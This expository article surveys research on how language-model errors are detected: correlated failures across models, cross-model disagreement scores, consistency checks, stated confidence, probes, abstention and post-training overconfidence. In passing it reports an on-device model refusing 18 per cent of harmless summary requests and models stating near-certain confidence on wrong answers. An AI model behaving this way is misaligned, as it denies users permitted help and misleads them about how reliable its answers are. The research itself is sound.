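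Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If program i fails with probability p_i, and the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

P = 1 − Π_i (1 − p_i) − Σ_i p_i Π_{j≠i} (1 − p_j)

If programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

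About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, several students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times, and another failed in 37 of the same cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make the same mistakes there. They limited their conclusion to this one problem, and claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

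Disagreement can still serve as a warning despite their result. They mention that the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. This setup can catch a fault in one program but not a fault that gives both programs the same wrong output.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Shape of Code analyzed each language separately and counted 426 such inputs for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. So nearly all of the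 429 inputs caused shared failures in every language, and changing the language did little to make the programs fail on different inputs.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. In 11,844 of the groups, the majority never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind theirs.

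### How often do language models share a wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used recorded answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models chose the same one 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

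They then used a regression to estimate which traits of a pair of models are associated with more shared wrong answers. Two models from the same company shared a wrong answer more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they overlapped more than an average pair from different companies, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

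Models from the same company make similar errors because developers reuse training data and methods and sometimes build one model from another. Two Llama models on Helm, one of which adds image input, gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. It is less clear why the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, and they cite evidence that different models represent text in similar ways internally. It is also possible that the questions strong models still get wrong have an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which would lead these models to the same answer.

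*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general, so two models that agree more often than random choice would predict need not be alike. The cause makes little difference to someone who treats agreement as evidence, though, because shared errors make that evidence weaker either way. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, whose joint failures matter in operation whatever the reason for them.

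The company effect also does not appear everywhere. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 once extreme values were limited, but errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike than errors from other models.

More recent models show the same pattern. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about 5 would be expected from each model's general preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, when about 3 would be expected, but 12 questions are too few to rule out chance.

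A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If n equally accurate systems have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments is about as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two replies. The errors of six of the strongest commercial models had an average correlation of 0.44, so the six together were worth about 1.9 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help, since the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. But the correlation between one of these judges and an open-weight judge was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore give a more independent second opinion, but it also makes more mistakes, so more of its objections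 will be false alarms.

The formula gives an even lower value for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and three people whose errors correlated at 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

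Contradictions between models cannot always be resolved. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3 per cent of questions, far more than their average correlation would predict. No rule for choosing among their answers could get those questions right.

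### Comparing a model with its peers

Even with these overlaps, other models can reveal errors that one model's own samples hide. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters) from different developers. To score one model's answer to a question, they did the following:

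1. Sample several answers from the model and measure the average similarity in meaning between them, on a scale where 1 means the same. One minus this average is the *aleatoric* score, AU.
2. Sample answers from the whole group of five and measure the average similarity between the model's answers and the group's. One minus this average is the *total* score, TU.
3. Subtract the first from the second. The difference, EU = TU − AU, is the *epistemic* score.

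Suppose a model's answers to each of two questions have a self-similarity of 0.95, so its aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 0.05 on both. Its similarity to the group is 0.90 on the first question, which gives an epistemic uncertainty (EU) of 0.05, and 0.40 on the second, which gives an EU of 0.55. The model looks equally certain on both questions, but its answers to the second are much less similar to those of the other models.

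The names of these scores can mislead. The aleatoric score measures only the spread of one model's answers, which can come from lack of knowledge as well as from ambiguity. The total score is one minus the similarity between models, because the self-similarity cancels when AU and EU are added.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the scores on ten tasks, including trivia, translation, summaries and school mathematics. They used a larger language model to judge whether each answer was correct. To keep the comparison fair, they computed AU from ten answers by one model and TU from two answers by each of the five models.

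Epistemic uncertainty (EU) separated wrong answers from right ones best where aleatoric uncertainty (AU) was lowest, that is, where the single model appeared most certain. Among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than right ones, and the difference shrank as AU rose. To save compute, some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first had high uncertainty, so they skipped the cases where a second model helps most.

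Over all answers, TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. The AUROC also rose for larger commercial models on a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still a weak signal. The score also helped a system choose which questions to answer. On HotpotQA, the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.304 to 0.206.

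EU had a higher AUROC on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, not on those where they disagreed most. When the models get the same questions right, their right answers resemble each other and their wrong ones differ. When they are good at different questions, a model may be right while its peers are wrong, and a high EU then wrongly marks its answer as unreliable. Summaries cause another problem, because several good summaries of one article can differ a great deal.

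The method cannot detect a mistake that all five models share. If they all always give the same wrong date, every similarity is 1, and AU, EU and TU are all zero, just as they would be if the date were right. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can be missed in this way when models have similar training data. Shared mistakes may partly explain why the gain was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they attribute the small gain to the variety of valid answers.

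A large gap between models does not always mean that one of them lacks knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 four-option questions, rotating the options so that the right answer appeared under each letter in turn. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern of shared errors depended on the letter of the right answer rather than on the question. This pattern came largely from one very small model, which answered A in 81 per cent of its replies to the original questions. Hamidieh and colleagues asked for written answers, so this bias should not affect their main results, but anyone who applies their idea to multiple-choice questions should rotate the options first. Ali also found that the agreement of two larger models flagged one model's errors better than 100 of its own samples did, so comparing models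 can be useful even if a gap between them does not always reflect missing knowledge.

The "kichwa" example in the first section showed that averaging several models' probabilities can hide their disagreement. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a system that instead keeps the lowest and highest probability that any model in a group gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. If one model gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and another gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the system answers Paris, because 0.55 is above 0.45. If the second model instead gives Paris 0.45 and Lyon 0.55, the system returns both cities.

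Using this rule, the system answered 73 to 91 per cent of questions on multiple-choice tests and was right on 89 to 98 per cent of those. When the researchers corrupted the text supplied with the questions, it answered 65 to 71 per cent of them, down from 87 to 92 per cent. The models in each group were small modifications of one base model, so they probably share any mistake that the base model makes confidently.

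### Checking related answers against each other

A single model can also contradict itself across different questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such contradictions as a general test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The test uses inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

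For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one. If a model gives 0.7 and 0.6, their sum is 0.3 too high, so at least one is off by 0.15 or more. The bound for two disagreeing systems uses the same arithmetic, which works before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and measured violations on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of cases with a violation above 0.2.

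| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A total or a record moves in only one direction over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

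The more capable model did much better on the first three checks but only a little better on Bayes' rule, which relates four separate forecasts. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations, according to a test that repeated identical questions. Both models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The checks also found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating a board without pawns or castling cannot change who should win, yet the rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions. Letting the program evaluate eight times as many positions in its search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary algorithm that looked for the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times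 as many failures as random sampling, so random tests can miss many failures even when they show a low failure rate.

Rewording a case can also reverse a model's decision. Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it first refused bail, then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

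In a more recent test of this kind, Ding shuffled the four options of 48 science questions and checked whether the model's most common answer stayed the same in content. It did on only 56 per cent of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. As the previous section described, GPT-4.1 usually gives the same answer when asked an identical question, so shuffling can expose contradictions that resampling misses.

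Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 passes the negation, paraphrase and Bayes checks but is useless as a forecaster. A model can also get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and its Bayes violations from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent, although these sets of questions were small. Training a model to pass a particular check may therefore leave the underlying errors in place while making the check useless as a warning.

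### Contradictions within a long text

A long text makes many related claims, so it can contain contradictions even if the model is asked no further questions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. A checker built on another language model extracted passages about details such as time, places and characters, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of each contradiction. For example, a character might be 45 in one scene and 50 the next day.

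GPT-5 with reasoning did best, with 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and the worst general-purpose model had 3.4. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Longer stories contained more contradictions, though the strength of the link varied widely between models.

Contradictions about geography appeared, on average, 31 per cent of the story's length after the original fact, or about 2,800 words later in a 9,000-word story. For sudden changes of narrator, the gap was under 5 per cent. A check that compares only neighbouring passages would therefore catch many changes of narrator but miss most errors about places.

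Li, Guo and colleagues also measured the entropy of two smaller models' word choices. It averaged 12 per cent higher in the contradictory passages than in the whole text for one model and 19 per cent higher for the other. They propose using high entropy to trigger a check while the model is still writing. They don't report how many contradictions such a trigger would catch or how often it would interrupt sound passages, and a difference between averages doesn't show either.

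The checker found 550 of 1,000 contradictions planted in 200 stories to test it, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists, who read the same stories and worked from the same list of error types, found 171. Because the checker missed 450, the rates above are probably too low, though planted contradictions may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by accident. The checker also counts a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending, as an error.

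## Can a language model tell that it is wrong, and does it say so?

Resampling and comparing models both require extra answers, which take time and money to generate. A single answer can also contain signs of uncertainty, and researchers look for them in three places.

| Where doubt can show | How to measure it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Average the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Anyone whose software reveals them |
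| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | Any user |
| Internal activations | Train a probe to read them | Someone who can run the model and record its inner layers |

Word probabilities, stated confidence and activations can disagree. A low word probability may only mean that there were many ways to phrase the answer. The model generates a stated confidence of 95 per cent token by token, like any other text, so the number need not match the probabilities behind the answer. Activations can hold information that never affects the text. Some researchers also use a hybrid called *P(True)*, asking the model whether its answer is true and measuring the probability it gives to the word "true".

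### Stated confidence in Apple's on-device model

Apple lets outside developers build apps on a language model of about three billion parameters that runs on the user's device. These apps typically show the model's answers without a larger model or a person checking them first. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the model through its public interface.

On factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. It gave 3,019 short answers with a confidence of at least 80, and only 858 of them were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. When the model could answer in its own format, the AUROC was still close to chance, at 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics. Three open models of similar size had the same problem, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52 on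 the same factual questions.

Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a user could spot the errors some other way. They measured 15 visible features of each answer, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether a confident answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the Apple model. They call that model's errors the hardest to detect of the four models, but Gemma's score was slightly lower, at 0.54. The features describe style, not meaning, so a user who knows the subject might still notice a mistake. Pandey and colleagues did not test people or record which version of the model they audited.

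The model also confidently invented answers to 69 per cent of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that does not exist. Yet it refused 18 per cent of 310 harmless requests for a summary.

Answer length was the only low-compute signal that helped predict errors, and it did so on only one task. Its AUROC was 0.68 on school mathematics but 0.51, about chance, on trivia. Pandey and colleagues think that length reflects difficulty when a model works through a problem, because the model takes more steps on harder problems and gets them wrong more often. Trivia answers are a few words long whether they are right or wrong, so their length doesn't help detect errors.

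Checking whether five sampled answers agreed did better on both tasks, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. Pandey and colleagues turned this check into a rule that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much, and tested it on 103 trivia questions. Without the rule, the model got 44 right and 59 wrong. With it, the model answered 29 questions and got 24 right, so the rule blocked about 54 wrong answers and about 20 right ones. On 76 questions with false premises, the rule cut confidently invented answers from 57 to 2, but this test is easy to pass because a program that never answered would have invented none.

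### How to train and test a probe

A probe for wrong answers is usually a simple formula with one weight for each number in the activation vector. Researchers train it in four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and have the model read or write a right or wrong answer to each.
2. Record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token of the answer.
3. Choose weights w and a constant b so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
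4. Measure the AUROC on questions that the probe has not seen, keeping all answers to one question on the same side of the split.

Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and training gives the weights (1.5, −0.5) and the constant −1. The activations (2, 1) then give 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. The activations (0.5, 2) give −1.25, so p is 0.22.

*The Confidence Manifold* applied this procedure to 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA's right and wrong answers. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy on one of these models.

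An even simpler rule worked about as well. It averages the activations of right and wrong answers separately, then checks which average a new answer's activations are closer to. With 25 labelled answers, this rule reached about 90 per cent of its final score on the smallest model.

Measuring distance to the two averages had an advantage over the model's own output only on questions that invite misconceptions. On one seven-billion-parameter model, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary collections, and the distance rule scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the distance rule stayed at 0.93. A model that has absorbed a misconception makes the same mistake when asked whether the misconception is true.

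Unlike in ordinary use, the models in these tests read ready-made answers instead of writing their own. The results therefore show that activations differ between true and false text, but not that a probe would catch a model's own errors, which is harder to establish.

### Why a probe may fail on new questions

Training a probe finds whatever difference best separates right answers from wrong ones, and truth may not be the only difference. If the wrong answers in one dataset are popular myths and the right ones are dry corrections, a probe can do well by recognising what myths sound like. That won't help it on a science quiz whose wrong answers aren't myths.

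*The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on TruthfulQA alone. Depending on the model, they averaged 0.39 to 0.66 across three other collections. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they usually ranked wrong answers as more likely to be right. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two probes had learned directions about 85 degrees apart, almost at right angles.

*The Confidence Manifold* interprets this as a signal that is present in every collection but points in different directions. The result could also mean that each probe learned some feature of how its collection was built. A score of 0.99 makes that quite likely for HaluEval, since few real tasks separate so cleanly. The simplest versions of this explanation don't hold up for TruthfulQA, where answer length alone scored only 0.54 and the probe still worked on reworded answers.

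Training on three collections at once raised the average AUROC on collections left out of training from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B. It barely changed for the small GPT-2 models, which scored 0.50 to 0.56 even after joint training. The GPT-2 models are smaller than the others and also lack post-training as assistants, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

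### Detecting a planted error without predicting its effect

A probe can also succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) used arithmetic chains of two to four steps in which the answer to an earlier step was replaced with a wrong one. Some wrong answers were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operation, unit or percentage. The study tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode.

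In every case, a probe distinguished altered chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the altered chains, the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always chose one of the two ends of the scale, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. Without reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 outputs. Goel and colleagues call this "knowing but not saying".

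The first half of that phrase has weaker support. The probe was trained to recognise a wrong number earlier in the text, and every altered chain contains one, so its training gave it little basis for ranking some altered chains above others.

The test of final answers was also small. Each model's 258 outputs cover three versions of 86 problems. Without reasoning, the models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems, so each model had fewer than 30 right answers that a planted error could have made wrong.

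The detection score also doesn't necessarily show that the models had noticed a mistake. For one model, a probe on the average of the raw word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored about 0.91, which means that much of the difference was visible in the words and digits themselves. However, Goel and colleagues found that a probe trained on four types of error could detect the fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91 each time, which suggests that the probes picked up more than the features of one type of error.

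They also had the model redo the suspect step. This cut the share of chains that the probe flagged from nearly all to 32 to 39 per cent, but the final answers did not improve overall. They claim only that a probe can read the planted error from the activations, and leave open whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer.

### Do models act on their confidence?

Abstention is a better test of whether a model uses its own confidence, because the model has to act on it. In the Google DeepMind study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues first had models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and used other questions to rescale it so that it was roughly calibrated. Then they asked the same questions again with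 a fifth option to abstain.

The confidence from the first round predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline in the second. The fitted curve is approximately

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − 0.77) / 0.20))

where C is the first-round confidence. At a confidence of 0.57 the model declines 73 per cent of the time, at 0.77 half the time and at 0.97 about 27 per cent of the time. Nobody had given it a threshold of 77 per cent, so Kumaran and colleagues call it implicit. It probably depends on the instructions, which warned that some questions might have no right answer (all of them did) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question or its subject did, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

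To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, directly through *activation steering*. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a "high-confidence" vector. Adding this vector while the model processed 500 other questions should make it answer more often, and subtracting it should make it abstain more often.

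The model abstained 28 per cent of the time without steering, 66.5 per cent when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent when steered most strongly towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability shifting between the real options and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

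This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a preference for the abstain option. Steering the model with it would then change abstention almost by construction.

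In a final round, the instructions set a confidence threshold, from 0 to 100 per cent, below which the model should abstain. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained much more often than instructed. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46 per cent. Gemma mostly did not follow the first wording of the instructions, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases before settling on one that worked. They excluded a fifth model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions.

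Acting on its confidence may not make a model much more reliable if that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, so it gave up about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the calibrated probability at 0.62. Steering Gemma from the least to the most confident setting nearly tripled the share of questions it answered, from 33.5 to 93 per cent, while accuracy on those answers fell only from 59 to 54 per cent.

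The models' stated confidence was even less related to correctness, but it helped to predict abstention in all four models analysed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with four models without reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to pass it to a user or reply "I don't know".

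Confidence ratings in words ("likely", "almost certain") separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option. The ratings in words were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13. For the option probabilities, the typical difference was only 0.02. Numerical ratings could be useless, as when Gemma 4 gave the top score of 100 to more than 98 per cent of its answers on one test.

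Such a gap could arise even if the rating is only an estimate of whether the answer is correct. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some limit, the rating will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness at close to chance. The main finding also held for four reasoning models. A user who asks a model how sure it is may therefore learn mostly whether it will stick to its answer. Training can inflate that confidence, as the next section explains.

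### When the prompt contains false information

A model may also be certain of a false answer because its prompt clearly states it. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked who the US president was. It answered "Joe Biden", which was right when its training ended. When the prompt also stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model answered "Oliver Trump", and the first token of its answer had a higher logit than before.

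To test this more widely, Zhou and colleagues took questions with supporting passages and had another language model write plausible but misleading passages. Three open models with seven to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. The researchers then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly before seeing the misleading passage and mostly got wrong afterwards. Uncertainty should rise on these questions, because the passage conflicts with what the model had learned. But it stayed low in all three models, and in Qwen and Gemma it clearly fell.

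The uncertainty measure has weaknesses. It is K / Σ(a_k + 1), where the a_k are the K largest logits, so it falls whenever those logits rise together, even if the probabilities stay the same. The comparison also used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer, so it would miss uncertainty elsewhere in the text. The sampled answers support the same conclusion, however. With a misleading passage, almost none of the 15 answers were right for many questions, so checking for disagreement would probably have missed many of these errors too.

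A model that answers from a passage can be rightly certain about what the passage contains even if the passage is false, so its low uncertainty is not really a malfunction. Corrupted text can make models less likely to commit to an answer, as noted in the previous section, but a fluent falsehood is harder to detect. This matters for systems that look up documents or pass one model's output to another.

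Zhou and colleagues recommend probes as a better signal. On TruthfulQA the best probe for each model scored 0.73 to 0.79, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.55 to 0.60. On trivia the two were nearly equal, at 0.78 to 0.82 and 0.77 to 0.81. These tests used questions without passages, so they don't show whether a probe would catch an error caused by a misleading passage.

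### Unspoken knowledge, or something else?

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe has found. Some believe that models often detect their own errors internally but don't express them. Steering offers some support for this view. When *The Confidence Manifold* steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction, the model's error rate on TruthfulQA ranged from 61 per cent at one extreme to 52 at the other. Random directions changed it by less than one point, so the probe's direction has some influence on what the model writes. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models that reason step by step can recognise their own false statements if they have learned enough about the subject, and catch more of them on subjects they know better.

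*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. When a model has learned nothing about an obscure person and guesses a birthplace, its internal state is unusual. But when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a strong association between the two names, and that association also gives the right answer to the question of where he studied.

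They tested this on 12,293 fill-in-the-blank facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classified the error as one of association. Otherwise, they classified it as one of missing knowledge. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from right answers in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

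| Signal | Missing knowledge | Learned association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The popularity of the subject, which can be measured without access to the model, was nearly as good as the probes at identifying errors of missing knowledge. That fits the claim that these signals mainly reflect how much the model has learned about a subject. Errors of association made up about 1 per cent of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29 per cent on the most popular ones, so they may be common in everyday use. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of error follows from the definition, since Cheang and colleagues chose the association errors because they resemble right answers in one respect. The study also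 covers only two models and short factual completions.

Neither position explains all the results. Cheang and colleagues' account predicts that probes should do badly on misconceptions, which are learned associations, but on TruthfulQA they do well. Probes also caught many of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, which is hard to explain if activations reveal only a lack of knowledge. But the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* often failed on new collections until they had been trained on several, which would be surprising if models had a general sense of truth. Most likely, activations contain some information about truth, mixed with stronger information about familiarity, and a probe trained on one kind of question uses whichever works for that kind.

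The difference between errors from missing knowledge and errors from misleading associations matters when developers use them to train a model to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that it got wrong because it lacked the knowledge, and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those it would have got wrong for the same reason, but only 28 per cent of those where an association would have misled it. It also declined 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on errors of association instead raised the refusal rate for that kind to only 33 per cent.

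## Does training erase the signals?

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a *base model*. Developers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which usually starts with examples of good replies, moves on to pairs of replies in which a person or another model preferred one, and sometimes ends with tasks whose answers a program can check. These stages also change how certain the model is and how much its answers vary, although nobody designs them to. Most of the signals in the last three sections depend on one or the other.

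### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues compared five base models of seven to 14 billion parameters with the assistants developers had made from them. All ten models answered the same 22,267 factual questions, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95 as a confident error.

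| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share of confident answers that were wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% | 23% |

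The assistants were confident more often overall, so they also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident right answers. The last two columns account for this. Answers with a confidence of 0.95 or higher should be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The base models met that standard, but between one in ten and one in four of the assistants' answers at that confidence were wrong.

Two annotators, blind to which model wrote each answer, checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 98.6 per cent to be definite falsehoods, so faulty marking can't explain the increase. The exact size of the increase is less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The Qwen3-8B assistant makes 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another, and post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy in one and raises it in another. Even in the table with the smaller increase, Qwen3-8B's confident errors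 rise tenfold.

Huang and colleagues also sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68 per cent of cases, the assistant kept giving the same false answer. Semantic entropy can't flag such answers, which explains why its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.51. Some assistants keep more of the signal. Phillips and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia questions with a small assistant model.

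Other researchers have found a similar narrowing by different methods. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models and assistants with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, the spread of their answers over different meanings was well calibrated, even in the smallest models, but post-training could break this calibration. Base models also became miscalibrated when they worked through mathematics problems before answering, in their case by being too unsure.

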